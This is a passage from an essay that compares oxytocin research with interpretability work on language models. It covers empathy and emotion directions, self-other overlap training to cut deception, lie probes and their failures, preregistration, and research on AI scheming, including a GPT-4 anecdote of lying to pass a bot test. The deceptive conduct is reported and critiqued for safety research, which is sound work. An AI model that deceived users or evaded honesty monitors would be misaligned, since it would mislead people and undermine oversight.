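| Emotional reactions, GPT-5-mini | +0.175 | +0.200 | +0.315 |
| Explorations, classifier | +0.930 | +0.350 | +0.680 |
| Explorations, GPT-5-mini | +0.325 | +0.235 | +0.185 |
| Interpretations, classifier | +1.080 | +0.470 | +1.360 |
| Interpretations, GPT-5-mini | +0.065 | −0.005 | +0.150 |

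The classifier shows very large gains for interpretations, but these nearly vanish when GPT-5-mini scores the replies. GPT-5-mini gave the unsteered replies between 1.75 and 1.88 out of 2, so those scores had little room to rise. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier effectively gives only 0 or 2 for interpretations, which may inflate the gains. Neither scorer measures small changes in understanding well, which supports Jisun's caution. Ha and colleagues collected no human ratings of the steered replies.

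They also gave the models personas, such as "a cynical person" or "a psychotherapist". Some personas changed the empathy scores a lot, but the three directions together accounted for only about 3 per cent of the squared change in activations. The low figure is not strong evidence against the directions, because three random directions in a space of some 4,000 dimensions would account for less than 0.1 per cent, and a cynical persona changes much in a reply besides its empathy. Stronger evidence is that large changes in the score for emotional reactions often came with very little movement along the corresponding direction. A model can apparently become more or less sympathetic in ways these directions don't capture, so a monitor that tracked only them could miss the change.

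### Emotion representations in Claude

Recognising emotions is part of empathy. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents 171 emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, averaged its activations over those stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral texts, to reduce the influence of differences unrelated to emotion.

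They tested the resulting directions on prompts that imply an emotion without naming it. They also changed only one number in a sentence, such as the dose of a painkiller that a user reports taking. The emotion directions responded to how dangerous the dose was, which is hard to explain by vocabulary or tone. Cadile's empathic and efficient texts couldn't be used for this kind of test because they differed from each other in almost every way.

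The direction for "loving" was active just before Claude replied to each of the 12 emotional prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this consistent with a tendency to give empathic replies. But the prompts ranged from a dead dog to a break-in and a quiet afternoon with tea, so the direction might instead represent a generally friendly manner. If it reflects empathy, it should be less active before replies to requests with no emotional content.

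To test steering, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and ranked the activities with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised its score by 212 points on average. Under the usual Elo formula, an activity that had been an even choice would win about 77 per cent of the time after that increase. Adding "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the directions that best predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them most (r = 0.85).

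Activation of the "blissful" direction had a correlation of 0.71 with the model's preferences, the same figure that Cadile reported for empathy. This correlation was based on 64 activities, while Cadile's was based on 12 texts, so its confidence interval is narrower, at approximately 0.56 to 0.81. However, "blissful" was one of the stronger examples among many emotions.

As Sofroniew and colleagues write, these findings don't imply that Claude has subjective experience. They also found that the directions follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, rather than the emotions of one character. When a user writes about a dead dog, an active "sad" direction may represent the user's sadness. Recognising that a person is sad is useful for empathy, but con artists can also recognise sadness.

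### Training models to overlap self and other

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) used an idea from the neuroscience of empathy to train models. They cite mirror-neuron theory and studies in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their brain responses to their own experiences and to those of others. They reasoned that if deception depends on treating another person differently from oneself, making a model's internal representations of itself and others more alike might reduce it.

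They trained models on pairs of unfinished sentences. One begins "You have the goal of stealing" an item and asks which room you would suggest to yourself, and the other is the same except that it is about Bob. Training makes the following quantity smaller:

D = average of (a_self − a_other)²

Here a_self and a_other are the activations for the two sentences at one layer, and the average runs over all the numbers in the list. The formula has no term that rewards an honest answer.

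In the test, the model and Bob both want to steal a valuable object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Pointing him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception.

| Model | Before training | Told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

These large reductions held when Bob's name or the wording of the question changed, but they did not always extend to new situations. In a treasure hunt, Mistral still deceived Bob 99.7 per cent of the time after training, although the two larger models stopped altogether. The models kept nearly all of their ability to predict where Bob would think an object was, so training had not simply removed their ability to distinguish themselves from him.

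It is less clear that overlap caused the improvement. Carauleanu and colleagues measured overlap in one set of the models' components to check that training had increased it, and it had in Mistral and CalmeRys. In Gemma it did not change, even though deception fell by about 90 percentage points. They then looked at another set of components, the attention layers, and found more overlap there. The training acts most directly on those layers, so the second measure is reasonable, but they turned to it only after the first had shown no change in Gemma.

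In an online exchange with a critic, Vaiana defended the result as surprising. The critic had argued that the honest room is the obvious answer to the question about oneself, so a model trained to treat both questions alike will naturally give it. Vaiana replied that the training sentences contain no information about what is in each room, and that the formula pulls both sets of activations towards each other equally. He had expected the models to choose each room about half the time, but they consistently chose the honest one.

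This is a fair answer to the claim that honesty was built into the training. But naming the room that holds the object is also the most direct answer to Bob's question, and a model might give it because it has become worse at using its own goal to plan a deception. Vaiana conceded that the team had not compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning or shown that it generalises robustly to other behaviour. A closer control would be to train a model in the same way on sentences about Bob and Oliver, with none about the model itself. If deception fell just as much, the overlap between self and other would not be the reason.

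Even a successful control would not establish a connection with empathy. The honest answer in the main test helps a burglar find something valuable, and no one measured whether the trained models became more considerate. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) relies more heavily on the analogy. It treats mirror neurons as a foundation of empathy and looks for similar patterns in artificial networks that could support ethical behaviour. Such patterns may exist, since it is efficient for a network to represent "I open the door" and "she opens the door" in similar ways. But that similarity would be just as useful for predicting how to deceive her.

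## Which mistakes recur, and where the comparison breaks down

Oxytocin researchers made at least nine mistakes that people who study language models could repeat. The table pairs each one with its closest counterpart in language model research. "Already seen" means that at least one published model study has the problem. Nobody has measured how common each problem is.

| Mistake | Oxytocin | Language models | Verdict |
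|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a mechanism after the hoped-for virtue | The "trust molecule" did not make investors expect more money back | Cadile's "empathy" direction may measure a lack of focus on the task | Already seen |
| Generalising from simple settings | A money game between strangers grew into a theory of morality | Probes trained on simple facts failed on role-play and on models trained to lie | Already seen |
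| Small samples | 58 investors in 2005 | 12 rated texts in Cadile's study | Already seen |
| An unvalidated measure | Blood tests on uncleaned plasma | Large gains in one part of empathy nearly vanished under a second scorer | Already seen |
| An unchecked intervention | Nobody knew how much of the spray reached the brain | Researchers know what they added to the activations, but not always what it represents | Unlikely for delivery, already seen for meaning |
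| Claiming specificity without testing the difference | An effect in the trust game but not in the risk game | Suppressing "deception" features changed claims of experience but not violent text, which scored near the bottom of its scale | Already seen |
| Judges who can see the condition | The experimenter in the 2010 envelope study knew who had taken oxytocin | AI judges know which trait they are scoring and may recognise steered text | Plausible but undocumented |
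| Unpublished failures | The Belgian laboratory's file drawer | A failed pilot of dishonesty steering surfaced only in a passing remark | Plausible but undocumented |
| Moderators found afterwards | Many claims that the effect depends on the person or the situation | Cadile put weak steering in a suicide scenario down to resistance where safety is at stake | Already seen |

Researchers found some of these examples only because they looked for them, as Ha and colleagues did when they had a second scorer grade the same replies.

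### The evidence behind the verdicts

Lie probes also have trouble outside role-play. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) introduces a test that separates what is true from what the user expects to hear, and many lie detectors fail it. A detector that tracks expectations would give its highest honesty scores to a model that flatters users.

Small samples are common in research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. Gupta and colleagues found that many of these studies used about 50 test questions, and some fewer than ten. When they rescored one set of answers using different AI judges and cut-offs, the share judged misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also audited DeceptionBench, a set of deception tests with a reported 97.1 per cent agreement with human raters, and found that 18 per cent of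 its scenarios lacked the facts needed to grade them.

In another experiment, a small model was trained on harmless but unpopular opinions about aesthetics, and almost 6 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. This resembles the improvement among autistic children on placebo, because without such a comparison, researchers would have attributed the whole 6 per cent to whatever they were testing.

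The comparison with oxytocin only partly holds for interventions, because software makes it easier to confirm that an intervention was delivered but doesn't ensure that it represents the right thing. A researcher who adds a direction to a model's activations can read the activations afterwards and confirm that they changed. Bugs still happen, so *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of speech transcription, included an audit to confirm that its manipulation had occurred. But a correctly added direction can still represent the wrong thing. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) tried to make models feel or act grateful. It used a manipulation check, but it also found that vocabulary alone perfectly separated the grateful texts from the control texts, so the direction might partly represent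 word choice.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) follows a common procedure in which a language model acts as judge, rating each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses the target trait. The judge's instructions reveal what the researchers hope to find, though not necessarily which replies they steered. If steering makes the text repetitive or odd, that could reveal the steered replies too. The study also records what the model does in each game, such as how many dollars it shares, which leaves less room for bias from the judge. Researchers could easily test for the problem by having the judge guess which replies came from the steered model. In the largest autism trial, researchers asked parents a similar question about the spray.

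### Do failures go unpublished?

Nobody in interpretability has released their unpublished results as the Belgian group did, so the evidence is indirect. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" on whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks. They knew of only two, and added a third with their own study of 113 datasets. They simulated a researcher who chose whichever probe did best on validation data, first from ordinary methods alone and then with probes built from autoencoder features added. The simulated researcher chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly when these probes were available. Autoencoders had no advantage under harder conditions either, such as scarce or mislabelled training data.

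In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the paper, the lead authors call their results "substantially more negative" than the ones they had posted a few months earlier. Early oxytocin results shrank in much the same way, but that took a decade.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful requests. Simple probes were nearly perfect, even when the requests were disguised in unfamiliar ways. Single autoencoder features could not fit even the training examples. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar disguises. The team then shifted its effort to other methods. It released the results as a forum post because it did not think they would make a good paper. The post is public, but someone who searched only for papers would have missed it.

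The largest count of failures comes from a neighbouring field, the study of models trained on biological data instead of text. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tested 141 hypotheses about such models. About 70 were clearly wrong and 30 were inconclusive. Some 40 looked at least partly right, but fewer than 15 of these survived the strictest control. Reporting only the 40 would have given the impression of a run of discoveries, most of them doubtful. The study calls selective reporting a common failure in interpretability, although its count doesn't measure how often other researchers do it.

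Negative results have become easier to find since Kantamneni and colleagues complained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* refers to a growing number of them and adds another. In its test, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the known features planted in artificial data, despite accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation. A reproducibility track at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, explicitly welcomes failures to reproduce earlier work. Interpretability research may therefore leave fewer negative results unpublished than oxytocin research did, but this is a guess until some laboratories list everything they tried.

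### Preregistration in interpretability

AI researchers have known about preregistration for years. According to *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), a NeurIPS workshop in 2020 and its successor used registered reports. The practice did not become standard, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it.

A few interpretability researchers now fix their tests before seeing the results, and some have published unfavourable results. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain the path it did not take in a simple symbolic world. Sion fixed the test in advance and ran the probe once on sealed data. The probe succeeded on 2 per cent of 293 pairs, while a comparison method that used only the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5 per cent.

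An exploratory follow-up then exposed a flaw in the design. A probe that detected which option the model had chosen could sometimes get the unchosen answer by elimination. Sion built matched worlds without this clue, and accuracy was 52.1 per cent, where guessing gives 50 (p = 0.18). Although the positive controls had passed, Sion concludes only that this probe failed to find a representation of the other path, which the model may still have. Few of the early null results on oxytocin were interpreted as carefully.

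Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, predicted that a geometric measure of twisting would be larger along active autoencoder features, but found it was about a quarter smaller. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) set its cut-offs before computing its main results and stated in advance that a null result would be more publishable. These examples show that preregistration is workable in this field, but they don't show that it is common.

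Preregistration also proves less in experiments on AI models than it does in a drug trial. A team that registers its plan before recruiting 677 men can't already know how they will behave, but someone with a downloaded model can run the whole experiment in an afternoon and register it the next morning. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. Vaccaro admits that this depends on researchers being honest. A stronger safeguard would be to register the analysis before the developer releases the model to be tested.

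### What model researchers can do that oxytocin researchers could not

Oxytocin researchers waited eight years for a human test of whether their spray reached the spinal fluid. Researchers studying an AI model can check an intervention at once, then undo it and try another. Replicating a result also takes little work. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe just to check that its code worked.

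Controls are also easy to run on AI models, whereas a pharmacologist cannot copy a volunteer and scramble one brain region in the copy. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, randomised controls need no retraining, and twenty of them are enough for a p-value below 0.05.

This access has already sped up criticism. Ten years passed between the 2005 trust experiment and the review that pooled its follow-ups. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published their lie probes in 2025, and by 2026 several groups had found conditions in which the probes failed.

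Even exact interventions can leave questions about causes open. When researchers remove part of a model, other parts sometimes compensate, so the behaviour survives even though the missing part normally contributes to it. *Dead Salmons* calls this the "hydra effect". Voles bred without the oxytocin receptor pose the same puzzle. AI researchers can look for the backup more easily because they can remove several parts of a model at once.

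### More choices and shorter-lived subjects

Most oxytocin researchers used the same dose and began their experiments within an hour of giving it. Probes have no such conventions, so the builder must choose a layer, which tokens to read, the training instructions and how to combine the scores. The censorship researchers searched over layers and pairs of instructions. They settled on layer 47 for one model and layer 20 for the other, with a different pair of instructions for each.

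A search like this can make a worthless probe look useful. Suppose somebody tries 20 layers with five sets of instructions, and none of the 100 resulting probes detects anything. Each probe gets an AUROC from 25 honest and 25 deceptive replies. The typical error due to chance is

√((25 + 25 + 1) / (12 × 25 × 25)) ≈ 0.08.

The best of 100 independent scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above 0.5, at roughly 0.71. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the best score in a real search would be somewhat lower, but it could still look like a modest success. Using separate data to choose the probe guards against this. Natarajan and colleagues set aside 50 replies from each of three datasets to pick their best all-round probe.

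Vaccaro shows how far such choices can move a result in experiments on models' behaviour. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number just seen. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the treatment of extreme answers and other choices. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as proof of a robust effect. Nobody has published an equally large study of honesty probes.

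Sample size is also harder to interpret for language models. The 677 men in the 2020 study roughly represented men in general. Ten thousand prompts given to Llama 3.3 70B provide a precise estimate for that model, but they are a sample of one for conclusions about language models in general. Results can differ greatly between models. The lie probe failed the bracket test on Llama but got a nearly perfect score on Gemma 3.

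The comparison also breaks down because AI models change. Oxytocin in 2026 is the same molecule as in 2005, so a replication after 15 years still tests the original claim. But developers replace their models within months. An old model that anyone can download remains available for replication, though the result may be weak evidence about its successors, and a company can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers. Findings about models therefore need routine retesting, which makes an inexpensive standard test more useful than a single definitive study.

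### What would show that a model has an honesty feature?

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence by what each lets researchers claim. Behavioural evidence establishes what a model does, functional evidence establishes what effects the behaviour has, and causal evidence establishes why it happens. They devised the levels for behaviour such as deception, so the levels need some adapting to apply to the claim "this model has an honesty feature".

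At the behavioural level, the claim would be that the feature is active in a larger share of honest replies than of dishonest ones. To support it, researchers would need to define honesty, decide how to establish what the model believes, and check the reliability of the people or software labelling the replies. They would also need to test sarcasm, fiction, honest mistakes and true answers that break an instruction. Most of the evidence on lie probes is behavioural, and much of it falls short because the tests left out such cases.

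Functional evidence would show that the feature affects something people care about. For example, staff given an alarm based on the feature might catch more false reports than staff without one, across different users, tasks and wordings. Gupta and colleagues want evidence from people when the claimed effect is on people. Herbster and colleagues made a good start with honesty steering, which roughly doubled an investigator's success at finding hidden behaviour, but the investigator was an AI.

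To support a causal claim about an honesty feature, researchers would have to test both adding and removing it. Adding it should make the model more honest and removing it should make the model less so, while the model's knowledge, general ability and obedience stay about the same. Random directions of equal size should not have this effect. The researchers would also have to say beforehand which result would prove them wrong. Work on refusal comes fairly close to this standard, but most work on honesty steering does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) addresses part of the problem for instructed deception by separating what a probe can read from what drives the model's answers.

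A claim can meet the levels in any order. The 2026 experiment on low-trusting men is causal evidence that the spray changes how much they send, though nobody knows how it does so or whether it matters outside a laboratory. Similarly, a feature could be a useful alarm without controlling anything. Gupta and colleagues suggest that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring or a note in a model's documentation, that functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model's use, and that causal evidence suits safety arguments that must hold in new conditions.

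### Precaution and exploration

One objection is that these standards take too long to meet. If a model might cause a catastrophe, waiting for proof could be fatal. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, but reply that weak evidence can justify action as long as nobody describes it as strong.

It seems right to guard against an unlikely danger while still reporting it as unlikely, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, which would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that an inspection that would prevent the loss uses 10 units. The expected loss is 50 units, so the inspection is worth it. The chance of a hidden goal is still 5 per cent, and anyone who reports it as 90 will make worse decisions about the next model.

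Precaution justifies inspecting a model when a deception feature is unexpectedly active, but it doesn't justify trusting a model because an honesty feature is active, since a mistake there removes a safeguard. The doctors who prescribed oxytocin for autism before the large trial were likewise acting on weak evidence of a benefit rather than of a danger.

The other objection is that a young field needs room to explore. Templeton and colleagues would not have found Claude's internal-conflict feature by following a preregistered plan. *Dead Salmons* therefore exempts exploratory work from its proposals. Vaccaro and Gupta and colleagues ask only that researchers label such work as exploratory and don't present it as a test.

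In oxytocin research, Declerck and colleagues presented the hint about low-trusting men as tentative, and researchers still tested it on new men. With a language model, the follow-up experiment might take a day instead of years, so there is less excuse for skipping it.

### Oxytocin or talking apes?

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2025), draws a different historical warning from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It compares them with research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers, who raised her like a child, took such moments as evidence of language without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance.

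The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for the same from his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he reviewed recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. Terrace published his analysis in 1979, and funders withdrew from the field.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on AI scheming up to mid-2025: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and language that assumes intent. In one famous story, GPT-4 hires a worker on TaskRabbit and lies to get past a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

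Ape-language research is the better comparison for experiments on what models do. Nim's trainers gave him cues without noticing, and a prompt can also contain unintended cues. The comparison even fits some of the work on probes. Von Klinski and colleagues found that a detector might be responding to the role-play instruction rather than the lie, which would make the instruction very like a trainer's cue. Naming a feature after its 20 most striking texts is also somewhat like the "water bird" claim, because both rely on striking examples.

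Oxytocin is a better guide than ape-language research once researchers claim to have found a mechanism. The ape researchers had no hormone to measure, no dose to deliver and no receptor to block, so their history offers few lessons about faulty assays, failed delivery or the difference between measuring a quantity and changing it. The claim that apes had language largely collapsed after a careful analysis, whereas the claim about oxytocin shrank to a modest effect in some men. As with oxytocin, a feature called "honesty" could easily turn out to represent something real but narrower than its name.

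We can't use either history to predict how often such claims will fail, because both were chosen as examples of failure. Other fields have begun with small samples and loose language and turned out to be right. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison breaks down because AI models, unlike chimpanzees, are rapidly becoming more capable. They also point out that the first non-human to master language was an AI system, which nobody could have learned from studying the chimpanzee Nim.
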